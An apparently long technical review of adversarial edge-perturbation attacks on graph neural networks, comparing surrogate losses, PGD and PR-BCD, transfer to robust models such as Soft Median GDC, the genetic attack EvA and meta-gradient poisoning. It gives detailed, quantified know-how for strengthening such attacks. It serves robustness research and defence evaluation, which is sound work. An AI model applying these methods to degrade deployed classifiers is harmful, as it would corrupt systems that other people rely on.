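Taken literally, a gain of more than 200% means a drop more than three times as large as CE's. On PubMed, GR-BCD with MCE lowered accuracy from 78.1% to 66.1% with a budget of 5% of the edges and to 59.2% with 10%, drops of 12.0 and 18.9 points. The literal claim would hold at these budgets only if CE's drops were below 4.0 and 6.3 points. Geisler and colleagues plot the PubMed comparison as curves, and their tables comparing the losses cover only Cora ML and Citeseer. They may have meant that MCE reaches more than 200% of CE's strength, a gain of more than 100%, which would agree with their other statements.

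In the greedy FGSM results for budgets up to 10%, only one comparison shows a gain above 200%, meaning that MCE lowers accuracy more than three times as much as CE does. On Citeseer with a 1% budget, accuracy fell by 2.1 points with MCE and 0.6 with CE, a ratio of 3.5. But if CE's result changed by 0.2 points, which is within its error bar, the ratio would be 2.6 or 5.3. In the other five comparisons on the two graphs, the ratio is between 2.0 and 2.5.

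## Why projected gradient descent needs the tanh margin rather than masking

Under greedy FGSM, masked cross-entropy (MCE) lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora ML more than any other loss. With projected gradient descent (PGD) and the same 10% budget, MCE lowered accuracy by only half as much, while the tanh margin was nearly as effective as it had been under FGSM. The difference arises because PGD enforces the budget by taking some weight away from every edge change at each step, and a masked loss does nothing to restore the changes that have already caused an error.

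### Fractional edge changes

PGD gives every pair of nodes a weight p between 0 and 1, which measures how far the attacker has flipped that pair. For two unconnected nodes, p = 0.3 adds an edge with 30% of the normal strength. For two connected nodes, it weakens their edge to 70%. All weights start at zero, and the attacker repeats three steps:

1. Run the GNN on the weighted graph and compute the derivative of the surrogate loss with respect to every p.
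2. Multiply each derivative by a step size α and add it to the corresponding p.
3. Project the weights back within the budget.

Geisler and colleagues write the whole update as

p ← clip( p + α · ∂L′/∂p − η )

where clip sets negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1. If the weights fit within the budget Δ after clipping, η is zero. Otherwise, η is the amount that brings their total down to exactly Δ. Suppose that the budget is one edge and that the gradient step has produced weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. Subtracting 0.25 from each and clipping gives 0.65, 0.35 and 0, which add up to 1. Every weight loses the same amount before clipping, however useful its edge is.

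A graph can't contain a fraction of an edge, so the attack ends by treating the weights as probabilities and drawing whole edges at random. Xu and colleagues made 20 draws, discarded those that exceeded the budget and kept the best of the rest. Geisler and colleagues replaced the first draw with the Δ node pairs with the largest weights, so at least one candidate always fits the budget.

Standard PGD stores a weight for every pair of nodes, which is impossible on large graphs. For arXiv, a citation graph with about 169,000 nodes, the full adjacency matrix would take 115 gigabytes. Geisler and colleagues therefore developed projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), which applies the same update to a random block of pairs. After each step, the attacker keeps the pairs that have gained weight, up to half of the block, and replaces the rest with new random pairs. In the last phase,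 the block stays fixed and the step size shrinks. Memory use then depends on the size of the block instead of the square of the number of nodes. Training a model on arXiv and attacking it with PR-BCD took less than two minutes. The random blocks don't seem to weaken the attack. On Cora ML, with the tanh margin and a 10% budget, PR-BCD lowered the GCN's accuracy to 64.5%, compared with 66.2% for standard PGD.

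### How a successful edge loses its weight

In the five-node example, nodes C and D have margins of 0.2 and 1.5. Suppose each node has one candidate edge, adding the full edge lowers that node's margin by 1, and the budget allows only one edge in total. The best choice is the edge at C, since one edge can't flip D.

The table shows PGD with MCE and a step size of 1. To keep the numbers simple, it leaves out the division by the number of correctly classified nodes.

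| Step | η | Weight of C's edge | Weight of D's edge | C's margin | C's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.18 | −0.25 | wrong |
| 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.39 | −0.25 | wrong |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.20 | wrong |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.74 | −0.06 | wrong |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | right |
| 6 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.04 | right |
| 7 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.76 | −0.04 | wrong |
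| 8 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.13 | right |

The first step misclassifies C, which then drops out of the loss. C's edge no longer has a gradient, while D's edge continues to grow. From step 3, the two weights together exceed the budget, and each projection subtracts the same amount from both edges. By step 5, C's edge is so weak that C is classified correctly again. C then returns to the loss and its edge regains weight. C is misclassified in step 7 and classified correctly again in step 8.

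Masking doesn't cause this problem while η is zero, but attackers usually use up the budget early. The comments in Debian's copy of an example script for PR-BCD recommend a step size that exhausts the budget "within a few steps". After that, η is positive and an edge needs a gradient just to keep its weight.

The final draw adds to the problem. An edge weight of just over 0.2 is enough to misclassify C in the weighted graph, so the weight of C's edge hovers around that value and D's edge takes the remaining 0.8. If the attacker picks the pair with the largest weight, the whole budget goes to D and causes no error. Geisler and colleagues mention two possible reasons why MCE is disappointing under PGD but describe only the oscillation. This gap between the weighted graph and the final graph may be another.

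An attacker who rounded the weights after every step and checked the accuracy would have found the right answer at step 1, when C's edge was still heavier. If they had used the value of MCE instead, they would have chosen D, because MCE falls when C drops out of the average. PyTorch Geometric uses the attack loss by default to select the best step and the best draw, but the user can supply another measure, such as the error rate.

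### Oscillation in the learning curves

The Carlini-Wagner (CW) loss has the same zero gradient past the boundary. Geisler and colleagues recorded accuracy during PGD attacks on the one-layer, directed GCN with a budget of 1% of the edges. On PubMed, accuracy under CW began to oscillate around 70% after about 25 steps, while the tanh margin lowered it to roughly 60%. The CW curves were also noisier than those for cross-entropy and the tanh margin on the other graphs, and on undirected graphs.

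These curves fit the explanation, since the weights would have filled the budget, and the projection would have begun to subtract η, at about 25 steps. The curves are less direct evidence about MCE, because Geisler and colleagues plotted them only for CE, CW and the tanh margin. The case against MCE is based on the gradient it shares with CW and on the classifier's accuracy after the attack.

The two masked losses should also behave slightly differently. When C becomes correctly classified again, MCE gives it more weight than D, so C's edge recovers. CW weights the two nodes equally. If their edges are equally effective, both edges gain the same amount and the projection then removes it, so C would stay correctly classified. Under CW, an edge recovers only if it lowers its node's margin more than the competing edges lower theirs.

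### Where an edge's weight settles

The update rule shows why the tanh margin behaves better. Once the budget is full, a fractional weight stays the same from one step to the next only if its gradient step exactly replaces what the projection removes:

α · ∂L′/∂p = η

An edge gains weight if its gradient is larger than η/α and loses weight if it is smaller. The gradient is the node's weight in the loss multiplied by how much the edge lowers the node's margin, so whether the edge keeps gaining weight depends on how the node's weight in the loss changes as its margin falls.

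Under the tanh margin, a correctly classified node's weight rises as it approaches the boundary. An edge that has started to gain weight therefore gains it faster, while the weights of edges at nodes farther from the boundary drop to zero. Past the boundary, the node's weight shrinks again, and the edge's weight stops growing when its gradient has fallen to η/α. For an edge that lowers the margin by 1 at full strength, this would happen at a margin of about −1.4 if η/α is 0.2, or about −0.9 if more competition for the budget raises the ratio to 0.5. Geisler and colleagues call this a "safe" distance from the boundary. If the edge loses a little weight, the margin moves back towards zero, the gradient increases and the edge recovers before the prediction changes.

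In the example with C and D, the tanh margin gives C's edge a weight of 0.89 after the first step and 1 from the second step on. C's margin is then −0.8. D's edge has no weight left, so the final draw can only choose C's edge.

With MCE, an edge's strength does not settle once its node crosses the decision boundary. The loss's weight on a node rises to about one half as the margin approaches zero, then drops straight to zero, so the edge gains strength while the node is correctly classified and loses it once the node is misclassified. With CE, the weight on a node keeps rising as its margin falls, so edges at badly misclassified nodes grow until they reach full strength. With NCE, the weight shrinks as soon as the margin starts to fall, so an edge at a confident node can settle at a fraction of full strength long before the node is misclassified. An attacker using NCE may therefore end up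 with many partly added edges that change no predictions.

### Moving the cut-off of the CW loss

The parameter κ in Xu and colleagues' version of the CW loss, min(−m, κ), could also provide a safe distance. Raising κ from zero moves the cut-off from m = 0 to m = −κ, because the loss equals −m above that point and is constant below it. PGD can still oscillate, but around −κ. In the table for MCE, C's margin never rises more than 0.13 above the cut-off. If the swings under CW were of a similar size, κ = 0.3 would keep C misclassified throughout. C's edge would also need a weight of about 0.5 to reach the cut-off, compared with 0.2 before, so it would be more likely to be selected in the final draw.

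A larger κ also makes the attacker spend more on nodes that start out misclassified, and E still counts as much as C.

Geisler and colleagues ran CW only with κ = 0, but they also report results for the opposite extreme, the raw margin, which has no cut-off. With a 10% budget on Cora ML, PGD reduced accuracy to 75.1% with CW and 73.3% with the raw margin. Removing the cut-off therefore lowered accuracy by less than two points, while the tanh margin lowered it by almost nine points compared with CW. A moderate κ could do better than either extreme, but they did not test one.

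### Results on the standard GCN

PGD lowered the GCN's accuracy on Cora ML from 82.7% to:

| Loss | 1% of edges | 5% | 10% | Drop at 10%, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCE | 82.1% | 79.6% | 76.9% | 5.8 |
| CW | 81.8% | 78.4% | 75.1% | 7.6 |
| ELU margin | 81.6% | 78.0% | 74.2% | 8.5 |
| MCE | 80.8% | 76.0% | 73.6% | 9.1 |
| Raw margin | 81.6% | 77.8% | 73.3% | 9.4 |
| CE | 81.5% | 76.7% | 72.0% | 10.7 |
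| Tanh margin | 79.7% | 72.6% | 66.2% | 16.5 |

The tanh margin is the strongest loss at every budget. At a 10% edge budget, it leads CE, the next best, by 5.8 points, with error bars of 0.3 points. Its drop is 2.5 times as large as CE's at 1%, 1.7 times at 5% and 1.5 times at 10%, so its relative advantage is greatest at the smallest budget.

Under PGD, MCE is weaker than CE at a 10% budget, the reverse of the greedy results. Its drop is 9.1 points, compared with 18.6 under greedy FGSM. At 1% and 5%, MCE is still slightly ahead of CE, but masking loses most of its advantage. The tanh margin barely changes between the two attacks, with drops of 17.4 points under greedy FGSM and 16.5 under PGD. CE is the only one of the seven losses that does more damage under PGD than under greedy FGSM at the 10% budget.

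Four of the losses help to separate two effects: concentrating on nodes near the boundary, and continuing to push them after they flip. The accuracies at 10% on Cora ML are:

| | Stops at the boundary | Continues past it, then eases off |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on all correct nodes | CW: 75.1% | ELU margin: 74.2% |
| More weight near the boundary | MCE: 73.6% | Tanh margin: 66.2% |

Compared with CW, a loss that keeps pushing nodes past the boundary improves the attack by 0.9 points, one that concentrates on nodes near the boundary improves it by 1.5, and the tanh margin, which does both, improves it by 8.9. Citeseer shows the same pattern, with accuracies of 65.4% for CW, 64.6% for the ELU margin, 64.1% for MCE and 59.4% for the tanh margin. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the four losses also differ in the exact shape of their gradients. But it suggests that an attacker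 using PGD needs to spend the budget on nodes that can be flipped and also push them far enough past the boundary that they stay misclassified.

The strongest PGD result is slightly weaker than that of greedy FGSM with MCE, which reached 64.1%. An attacker therefore doesn't need PGD against a standard GCN, though PGD is more useful against other models. Geisler and colleagues then used MCE for their greedy attacks and the tanh margin for their other global attacks.

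### Losses in current use

Attack software has largely adopted this division, although the names of the losses can be misleading. GreatX, a library of attacks on GNNs, calls its default PGD loss the "margin loss", but the code applies tanh to the logit margin before averaging. GreatX also offers CE as an option. In PyTorch Geometric, "margin" is the raw margin, and the tanh margin has a separate name.

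PyTorch Geometric offers the tanh margin for PR-BCD but uses the probability margin, −ψ, by default. The two are close relatives: with two classes, −ψ equals tanh(−m/2), so the default is a tanh margin computed on halved logits. It also has its largest gradient at the boundary and fades on both sides, only more slowly. The table gives each node's weight as a share of the weight at the boundary:

| Node | Logit margin m | Tanh margin | Probability margin |
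|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| D | 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| E | 4 | 0.001 | 0.07 |

The probability margin is less selective, but it gives nodes like D a better chance of getting enough weight to flip. It would also avoid the oscillation in the example with C and D, because C's weight stays above D's even after C is misclassified. GreatX lets the user divide the logits by a constant before computing the loss. With two classes, setting the constant to 2 would turn its tanh margin into the probability margin. With more than two classes, no constant does this, but the probability margin still levels off for confident errors.

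Researchers often rely on these defaults. In *TrustGLM*, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested models that combine graphs with large language models by running PR-BCD on a GCN and applying the changed graph to those models. They set the block size and step size but kept PyTorch Geometric's defaults for everything else, including the loss, which is the probability margin in the library's current code. On the arXiv dataset, the global attack lowered the accuracy of one model, LLaGA, from 73.2% to 45.7%. *Robust Graph Learning Against Adversarial Evasion Attacks via Prior-Free Diffusion-Based Structure Purification* (2025) also refers to the library's code for PR-BCD and tests a defence with an attack budget of 10% of the edges.

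*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) compared PGD, PR-BCD and other attacks on selected target nodes, each with its own budget, a setting in which the choice of loss should matter less. With one edge change per target, PR-BCD got a GCN to misclassify 32.1% of the targets on Cora, and PGD got it to misclassify 29.3%. Because the targets do not share a budget, these figures do not measure how well either attack would divide one.

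LR-BCD, described in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023), comes between these two settings. It extends PR-BCD with a projection that limits the number of changes at each node as well as the total. The limit prevents the attacker from using the whole budget on a few nodes, but CE still favours the many nodes that are already misclassified. Masking also remains a problem, because edges at misclassified nodes still lose weight in the projection and need a gradient to regain it.

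## Large budgets, robust models and direct search: where boundary focus stops helping

Boundary-focused losses save edge changes by skipping nodes that take many changes to misclassify. This helps while easier nodes remain and the attack targets the model whose boundary the attacker has measured. With a very large budget, or when the attacker applies the changed graph to a more robust model, older losses can match or outperform boundary-focused ones. An attacker can also drop the surrogate loss and search directly for the edge changes that minimize the model's accuracy. On some graphs, this does far more damage than a gradient attack with the tanh margin.

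### When the easy nodes run out

The tanh margin gives node E, with a margin of 4, about 1/700 of C's weight. With few edges, this stops the attacker from wasting them on E. With many, it can stop the attacker from ever reaching E. In the earlier five-edge example, each new edge lowers C's margin by 0.3, D's by 0.4 or E's by 0.6. Raising the budget to 14 edges changes which loss does best under greedy FGSM:

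| Loss | Accuracy after 5 edges | Accuracy after 14 edges | Edges at C, D and E after 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELU margin | 60% | 0% | 1, 5, 8 |
| Tanh margin | 40% | 20% | 6, 8, 0 |
| MCE | 20% | 0% (after 12) | 1, 4, 7 |

The ELU margin, which gives every correctly classified node the same weight, attacks E first. With a budget of five edges this is the worst possible choice, but with 14 the attacker has enough edges left to flip D and C as well. The tanh margin keeps lowering the margins of C and D after both are misclassified, because it gives even a badly misclassified C or D more weight than E.

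Geisler and colleagues saw the ELU margin become a strong choice at large budgets. They suggest that it then makes sense to start on the confident nodes early, since these are presumably the hardest to flip. On the two small citation graphs, the ELU margin gains on the tanh margin as the budget grows. By 25% of the edges it is slightly ahead under greedy FGSM on Cora ML, where it lowered accuracy to 53.5% and the tanh margin to 54.1%, but it is still behind in the other three comparisons. The table gives the accuracy lost by a standard GCN under the ELU margin as a share of the accuracy lost under the tanh margin:

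| Attack | 1% of edges | 5% | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy FGSM, Cora ML | 50% | 70% | 77% | 102% |
| Greedy FGSM, Citeseer | 67% | 76% | 82% | 91% |
| PGD, Citeseer | 45% | 52% | 57% | 71% |
| PGD, Cora ML | 37% | 47% | 52% | 68% |

With PGD and a budget of 25% of the edges on Cora ML, the tanh margin lowered accuracy to 53.7%. The next best losses were the raw margin (60.1%), CE (61.8%) and the ELU margin (63.1%). Under greedy FGSM on Citeseer, the tanh margin and MCE were almost equally effective, lowering accuracy to 44.7% and 44.8%, and the ELU margin was slightly weaker at 47.1%.

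On the much larger arXiv graph, the ELU margin was slightly stronger than the tanh margin once the budget exceeded 7.5% of the edges. This percentage is not comparable with those for the smaller graphs, because Geisler and colleagues attacked only the test nodes, 29% of the graph, but counted the budget as a share of all edges. They estimate that this gave the attacker about four times as many edges per attacked node as on the smaller graphs, so 7.5% on arXiv corresponds to roughly 30% on Cora ML.

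arXiv also had few easy targets left at a budget of 7.5% of the edges. PR-BCD, the version of PGD that works on random blocks of node pairs, used the tanh margin to lower the GCN's accuracy from 70.6% to 35.1% with a 5% budget and to 23.5% with 10%. So at 7.5%, the model already misclassified most of the nodes it had originally got right, and the rest were probably those that take the most edge changes to flip. Geisler and colleagues consider budgets above 25% unrealistic for most applications, so this limit on boundary focus matters mainly when the attacked nodes are a small part of the graph.

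### Applying the attack to a more robust model

A surrogate loss guides an attack using the margins of the model that supplies the gradients. If the attacker uses the changed graph against another model, the nodes near the first model's decision boundary may not be near the second's. Geisler and colleagues tested this by computing attacks on a standard GCN and applying them to seven other models.

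The most informative of these is their own defence, Soft Median GDC. In a GCN's weighted sum, one unusual neighbour can shift the result far. The Soft Median gives less weight to neighbours whose representations lie far from the neighbourhood's median, so an attacker must control about half of the neighbours to move the result arbitrarily far. GDC (graph diffusion convolution) is a preprocessing step that replaces the original edges with weighted links from each node to the nodes that random walks starting there often reach.

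The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the two models lost on Cora ML with a budget of 10%. Before the attack, the GCN classified 82.7% of the test nodes correctly and Soft Median GDC 82.4%.

| Loss | FGSM: GCN | FGSM: Soft Median GDC | PGD: GCN | PGD: Soft Median GDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE | 9.1 | 7.1 | 10.7 | 7.9 |
| Raw margin | 13.1 | 4.8 | 9.4 | 3.8 |
| CW | 11.8 | 3.2 | 7.6 | 2.5 |
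| NCE | 9.6 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 2.0 |
| ELU margin | 13.4 | 3.6 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| MCE | 18.6 | 5.5 | 9.1 | 3.2 |
| Tanh margin | 17.4 | 9.1 | 16.5 | 6.6 |

With PGD, CE lowered Soft Median GDC's accuracy to 74.5%, compared with 75.8% for the tanh margin. CE kept about three quarters of the effect it had on the GCN, while the tanh margin kept 40%. With greedy FGSM, the tanh margin was still stronger, lowering accuracy to 73.3%, compared with 75.3% for CE. MCE, the strongest loss against the GCN under FGSM, was weaker than CE against Soft Median GDC.

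Geisler and colleagues conclude that, with a few exceptions, their choice of losses holds for other models too. The exceptions follow a pattern, since CE beat the tanh margin on all three models they tested that aggregate neighbours in this robust way, on both Cora ML and Citeseer, with PGD at 10% and 25% of the edges. CE's lead on Soft Median GDC grew with the budget, from 1.3 points at 10% to 3.2 at 25% on Cora ML. At 1% the tanh margin was slightly ahead. The tanh margin was clearly more effective against two other defences, Jaccard GCN and RGCN. With PGD at 10%, it cut accuracy to about 67% on both, compared with about 72% for CE. Jaccard GCN is an ordinary GCN that first deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features, so an attack that suits a GCN should mostly suit it as well.

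Nobody has tested why CE transfers so well, but the results in the table suggest a possible explanation. The two losses that hurt Soft Median GDC most, CE and the tanh margin, both favour nodes with low confidence and keep pushing them after they are misclassified. MCE only favours low-confidence nodes, the raw margin only keeps pushing misclassified ones, and both do less damage. A model with a slightly different boundary may well correctly classify a node that the GCN barely gets wrong, so pushing the node further past the boundary may help the attack transfer, even though it is wasteful against the GCN itself.

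CE tends to add many edges to the same nodes, which could also help. A single hostile neighbour has little effect on a median, but several together may outnumber the genuine ones and shift it. Budget spent on nodes that the GCN misclassifies from the start is also not entirely wasted if the other model classifies some of them correctly. PGD with the tanh margin stops strengthening an edge once the node is a moderate distance past the GCN's boundary, which may not be far enough for a robust model. Greedy FGSM adds only whole edges, so it tends to push nodes further past the boundary.

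### Attacking the robust model directly

Changing the loss gains an attacker much less than computing the attack on the target model itself. When Geisler and colleagues ran PR-BCD directly on Soft Median GDC, with a 10% budget on Cora ML, the model's accuracy fell to 69.0%. When they computed the same attack on the GCN and transferred it, accuracy was 75.2%. Attacking the model directly thus lowered accuracy by a further 6.2 points, while replacing the tanh margin with CE in the transferred PGD attack lowered it by 1.3.

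The ranking of the optimisers also changed under direct attack. Against a GCN, the greedy attack GR-BCD was slightly stronger than PR-BCD, reducing accuracy to 61.9% compared with 63.5%. Against Soft Median GDC it was much weaker, leaving accuracy at 74.9% compared with 69.0% for PR-BCD. Geisler and colleagues infer that a GCN's gradient on the unchanged graph predicts the effect of an edge flip unusually well. On other models, an attacker benefits from revising early choices. However, they used MCE for greedy attacks and the tanh margin for PR-BCD, so part of the difference could come from the loss.

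Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, argued for adapting attacks to the model in general. They chose seven popular defences before running any experiments and designed a separate attack for each. For global attacks, they measured robustness as the area between the model's accuracy-versus-budget curve and the accuracy of a network that ignores the edges. The adapted attacks lowered the defences' measured robustness by 40% on average compared with attacks transferred from a GCN, and almost half of the defences were less robust than an undefended GCN. In 15 of 16 comparisons, the attack designed for a model was stronger than any transferred from another model.

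Mujkanovic and colleagues put much of their work into recovering useful gradients. The SVD-GCN defence, for example, replaces the adjacency matrix with a simplified approximation whose gradients are unstable, so they used a smoother function while searching for an attack and the real defence for the final test. The best edges to change also differ between models. Deleting edges was disproportionately effective against Soft Median GDC and two other defences, whereas earlier attacks tended to insert edges between dissimilar nodes.

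Boundary focus remained useful when attacks were adapted to the defence. Mujkanovic and colleagues rejected CE for these adaptive attacks and mostly used the tanh margin or the probability margin. Their strongest global evasion attacks were mainly PGD with one of those two losses. This suggests that CE's advantage on Soft Median GDC comes from transferring attacks between models and would disappear in a direct attack, although they did not publish a loss-by-loss comparison on that defence.

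Ngo and colleagues found only marginal differences between adapted and transferred versions of PR-BCD, but they attacked single nodes with separate budgets. On Cora, the success rate of the transferred attack, which was computed on a substitute model, still fell from 32.1% against a GCN to 8.1% against GNNGuard, a defence that filters out edges between dissimilar nodes. A simple attack without gradients succeeded 13.2% of the time against the GCN and 6.3% against GNNGuard, where the 1.8-point difference between the two attacks was well within the spread between runs.

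### A genetic search for damaging edges

All the attacks so far follow the slope of a surrogate loss. Akhondzadeh and colleagues replaced the gradient with a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly combines and randomly alters its best solutions so far. Their attack, EvA, works as follows:

1. Create 1,024 random candidates. Each is a list of node pairs to flip, no longer than the budget allows, and every pair includes at least one attacked node.
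2. Apply each candidate to the graph, run the GNN and record the accuracy on the attacked nodes.
3. Choose parents by drawing two candidates at random and taking the one that leaves the lower accuracy.
4. Combine pairs of parents by cutting their lists at random points and joining pieces from both.
5. Replace each node pair in the new lists with a random one with a probability of 1%.
6. Keep the best candidates and repeat, usually for 500 rounds.

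Each replacement pair in step 5 must include an attacked node that the candidate has not yet flipped. Like the mask in MCE, this rule directs new edges away from nodes that are already misclassified, although such a node can still be the other end of an edge.

EvA needs only the model's predictions, not its weights or gradients, but it ran the model on about half a million candidate graphs in tests where PR-BCD took 600 gradient steps. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found that EvA kept improving with a larger population or more rounds, whereas PR-BCD gained almost nothing from larger blocks or more steps.

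They report that EvA lowers accuracy by about 11% more on average than the best earlier attack. Against a GCN with a 10% budget, the accuracies were:

| Graph | PR-BCD with the tanh margin | EvA | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora ML | 58.5% | 42.0% | 16.5 |
| Citeseer | 74.3% | 58.3% | 16.0 |
| PubMed | 55.5% | 42.9% | 12.6 |

The advantage was much smaller, at 1.9 points, on a graph of computer products sold by Amazon. On arXiv with a 1% budget, the basic version of EvA was slightly weaker than PR-BCD (66.9% against 66.3%), probably because the number of possible edges grows with the square of the number of nodes. Splitting the attacked nodes into 98 groups and attacking them one group at a time strengthened EvA, lowering its result to 61.1%. Splitting also made PR-BCD considerably stronger, but EvA stayed ahead.

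These figures are not directly comparable with those of Geisler and colleagues, because Akhondzadeh and colleagues count the budget as a share of the edges that touch attacked nodes, and they train the model on only part of the graph and add the test nodes later. They chose this inductive setting because *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* had identified fundamental problems with the usual transductive setting, where the whole clean graph is available during training and a model could appear robust by memorising it.

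The benefit of direct search depends heavily on whether the test is inductive or transductive. With a 15% budget on Cora ML, EvA reduced accuracy to 37.7% in the inductive tests, 15 points below PR-BCD's 52.7%. In a transductive test with the same budget, all three attacks that Akhondzadeh and colleagues compared left the GCN's accuracy between 58.7% and 60.8%. Direct search may therefore add little on this graph in the transductive setting, where Geisler and colleagues compared their losses.

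### Accuracy as the objective

A genetic algorithm only has to rank candidates, so it doesn't matter that accuracy has no useful gradient. With about 280 attacked nodes on Cora ML, accuracy changes in steps of roughly 0.36 percentage points, which is fine enough to distinguish many candidates. Akhondzadeh and colleagues compared three objectives within EvA. The attack used its budget poorly with CE, did much better with a margin-based loss, and did best with accuracy, though only slightly better than with the tanh margin.

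Unlike the tanh margin, accuracy doesn't reflect partial progress. If a candidate lowers D's margin from 1.5 to 0.5, its score doesn't show that D is now closer to being misclassified. With hundreds of targets, some other node usually flips and provides a signal, but with one target every unsuccessful candidate gets the same score and the search becomes random. Akhondzadeh and colleagues therefore returned to the tanh margin for attacks on single nodes, so direct search removes the need for a surrogate loss only when there are many targets.

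### Separating the loss from the optimiser

EvA differs from PR-BCD in both objective and search method, and the Cora ML results at a 10% budget help separate the effects of the two. The GCN's accuracy before the attack was 81.1%.

| Search method | Objective | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic, random replacement pairs | CE | 76.9% |
| Genetic, improved replacement rule | CE | 68.8% |
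| PR-BCD | Tanh margin | 58.5% |
| Genetic, random replacement pairs | Accuracy | 48.3% |
| Genetic, improved replacement rule | Accuracy | 42.0% |

Replacing CE with accuracy improved the genetic search by 27 to 29 points, while the improved replacement rule added only 6 to 8. The label on the 68.8% result is uncertain, because Akhondzadeh and colleagues list almost identical figures elsewhere as a re-implementation of the older genetic attack by Dai and colleagues, which also used CE. If the re-implementation label is right, the 68.8% may not reflect the new rule, but the comparison between the two searches with random replacement pairs still shows a gain of 28.5 points from the objective alone.

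A genetic search with CE was therefore much weaker than a gradient attack with the tanh margin, so dropping gradients does not by itself make an attack stronger. The objective also seems to matter more in the genetic search than in gradient attacks. In the PGD tests by Geisler and colleagues, replacing CE with the tanh margin gained only 5.8 points on the same graph and at the same nominal budget. One possible reason is that a gradient attack uses only the slope of the loss, which also depends on how strongly each node responds to an edge, while the genetic search selects candidates by their total loss. Under CE, a candidate that greatly increases the loss on a few already misclassified nodes can then beat one that causes several new errors.

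Most of the 16.5-point gap between PR-BCD and EvA probably comes from their different search methods. Replacing accuracy with the tanh margin weakened EvA only slightly, so the loss can explain only a small part of the gap. Akhondzadeh and colleagues draw the same conclusion and suggest that PR-BCD gets stuck in local optima.

Their attacks on single nodes are a cleaner comparison, because both methods used the tanh margin. PR-BCD did better with one edge change, and EvA did better with two or more. With up to ten changes per node on Cora ML, PR-BCD failed on 16 nodes and EvA on two. Akhondzadeh and colleagues attribute this to combinations of edges, such as the pairs of flips mentioned earlier that lower the loss separately but raise it together. A gradient misses these because it estimates the effect of each flip on its own.

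### More edges at confident nodes

Akhondzadeh and colleagues also examined where EvA and PR-BCD used a 10% budget. Both used most of it on nodes with few neighbours, but EvA used more than PR-BCD on nodes with many neighbours and on nodes with high margins. They take this as a sign that EvA finds solutions beyond the usual strategy of attacking the most fragile nodes.

This need not contradict Proposition 1, which says that an attacker should flip the nodes with the smallest margins first. The proposition assumes that nodes are independent and that the number of edge changes needed to flip a node depends only on its margin, and either assumption could fail here. An edge change meant to flip one node might also flip a confident neighbour, or a confident node might take few changes to flip because it has few neighbours. The pairs of edge flips with surprising joint effects are weak evidence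 against the independence of the attacked nodes, because Akhondzadeh and colleagues looked for pairs that meet at the same node. These pairs show that the effects of edge flips don't simply add up, which can happen even if the attacked nodes are far apart.

Another possible explanation is consistent with the proposition. An attacker who targets nodes in order of increasing margin reaches more confident ones as the number of flipped nodes grows, and EvA flips many more nodes than PR-BCD. If the attacked nodes on Cora ML have an average number of neighbours, a 10% budget is about 150 edges. Based on the accuracies, EvA caused roughly 110 new errors with these edges and PR-BCD about 63.

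EvA thus used about 1.4 edges per new error and PR-BCD about 2.4. The single-node attacks described earlier needed an average of 1.3 edges per node on a similar graph. EvA's efficiency therefore doesn't require edges that flip several nodes at once, and PR-BCD seems to fall short more because it misses the right edges than because it targets the wrong nodes. Comparing the margins of the attacked nodes when both attacks have caused the same number of errors would show whether EvA targets confident nodes or reaches them only after flipping the less confident ones.

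## Similar losses for poisoning, multi-label nodes and image segmentation

An attacker faces the same budget problem whenever one set of changes has to alter many predictions. This happens in poisoning attacks, in graphs whose nodes have several labels, and in image segmentation, where a model classifies every pixel. Most of the solutions, like the tanh margin, give little weight to predictions that are already confidently wrong. Several of the experiments change only the loss, so they also show how much it contributes to an attack's strength.

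### Gradients through retraining

In an evasion attack, a new edge affects a node's logits only by changing the features that reach the node. In a poisoning attack, the edge also changes what the model learns. Zügner and Günnemann's MetaAttack of 2019 takes both effects into account. If the attacker trains a surrogate model with T gradient steps and a learning rate α, its final weights are

θ_T = θ₀ − α Σ_s ∇_θ L_train(θ_s, Ã), summed over the steps s = 0 to T − 1

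Every term in the sum depends on the graph, so the attacker can differentiate the final weights with respect to each edge. The full derivative of the attack loss is called the meta-gradient:

∂L′/∂Aᵢⱼ = Σᵥ (∂L′/∂zᵥ) · ( ∂zᵥ/∂Aᵢⱼ + ∂zᵥ/∂θ_T · ∂θ_T/∂Aᵢⱼ )

The first term in the brackets is the same as in an evasion attack, and the second captures the effect through training. The attacker flips the edge with the best score, retrains the surrogate model and repeats. The attack loss still enters only through ∂L′/∂zᵥ, so its weighting of the nodes matters in the same way as before.

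Poisoning attackers usually know the labels of only the training nodes, which are often 10% of the graph. For the other nodes they use pseudo-labels, the predictions of a surrogate model trained on the clean graph. Because these labels are the surrogate's own predictions, cross-entropy (CE) has few misclassified nodes to favour at first, as in the PGD tests by Xu and colleagues. Pseudo-labels can also be wrong, and pushing a node away from a wrong label may correct its prediction, but they still help the attacker. In tests on Cora in *Surrogate as Teacher* (Peng and Xu, 2026), MetaAttack left a GCN with an accuracy of 78.5% using the training nodes' labels (Meta-Train) and 75.2% using pseudo-labels (Meta-Self).

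### GraD: replacing log p with p

Meta-Self maximises CE, which is −log p, where p is the probability of a node's pseudo-label. The derivative of CE with respect to p is −1/p. Liu and colleagues point out that a node with p = 0.1 therefore has a derivative of size 10, four times that of a node with p = 0.4, although the model probably misclassifies the first node already. Their attack, GraD (gradient debias), drops the logarithm and maximises −p, so the derivative with respect to p is −1 for every node.

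Liu and colleagues describe this as giving all nodes equal importance, but that is true only in terms of probabilities. An edge acts on the logits, and p barely responds to the logits when it is close to 0 or 1. The derivative of p with respect to the true class's logit is p(1 − p), so the two losses have these derivatives:

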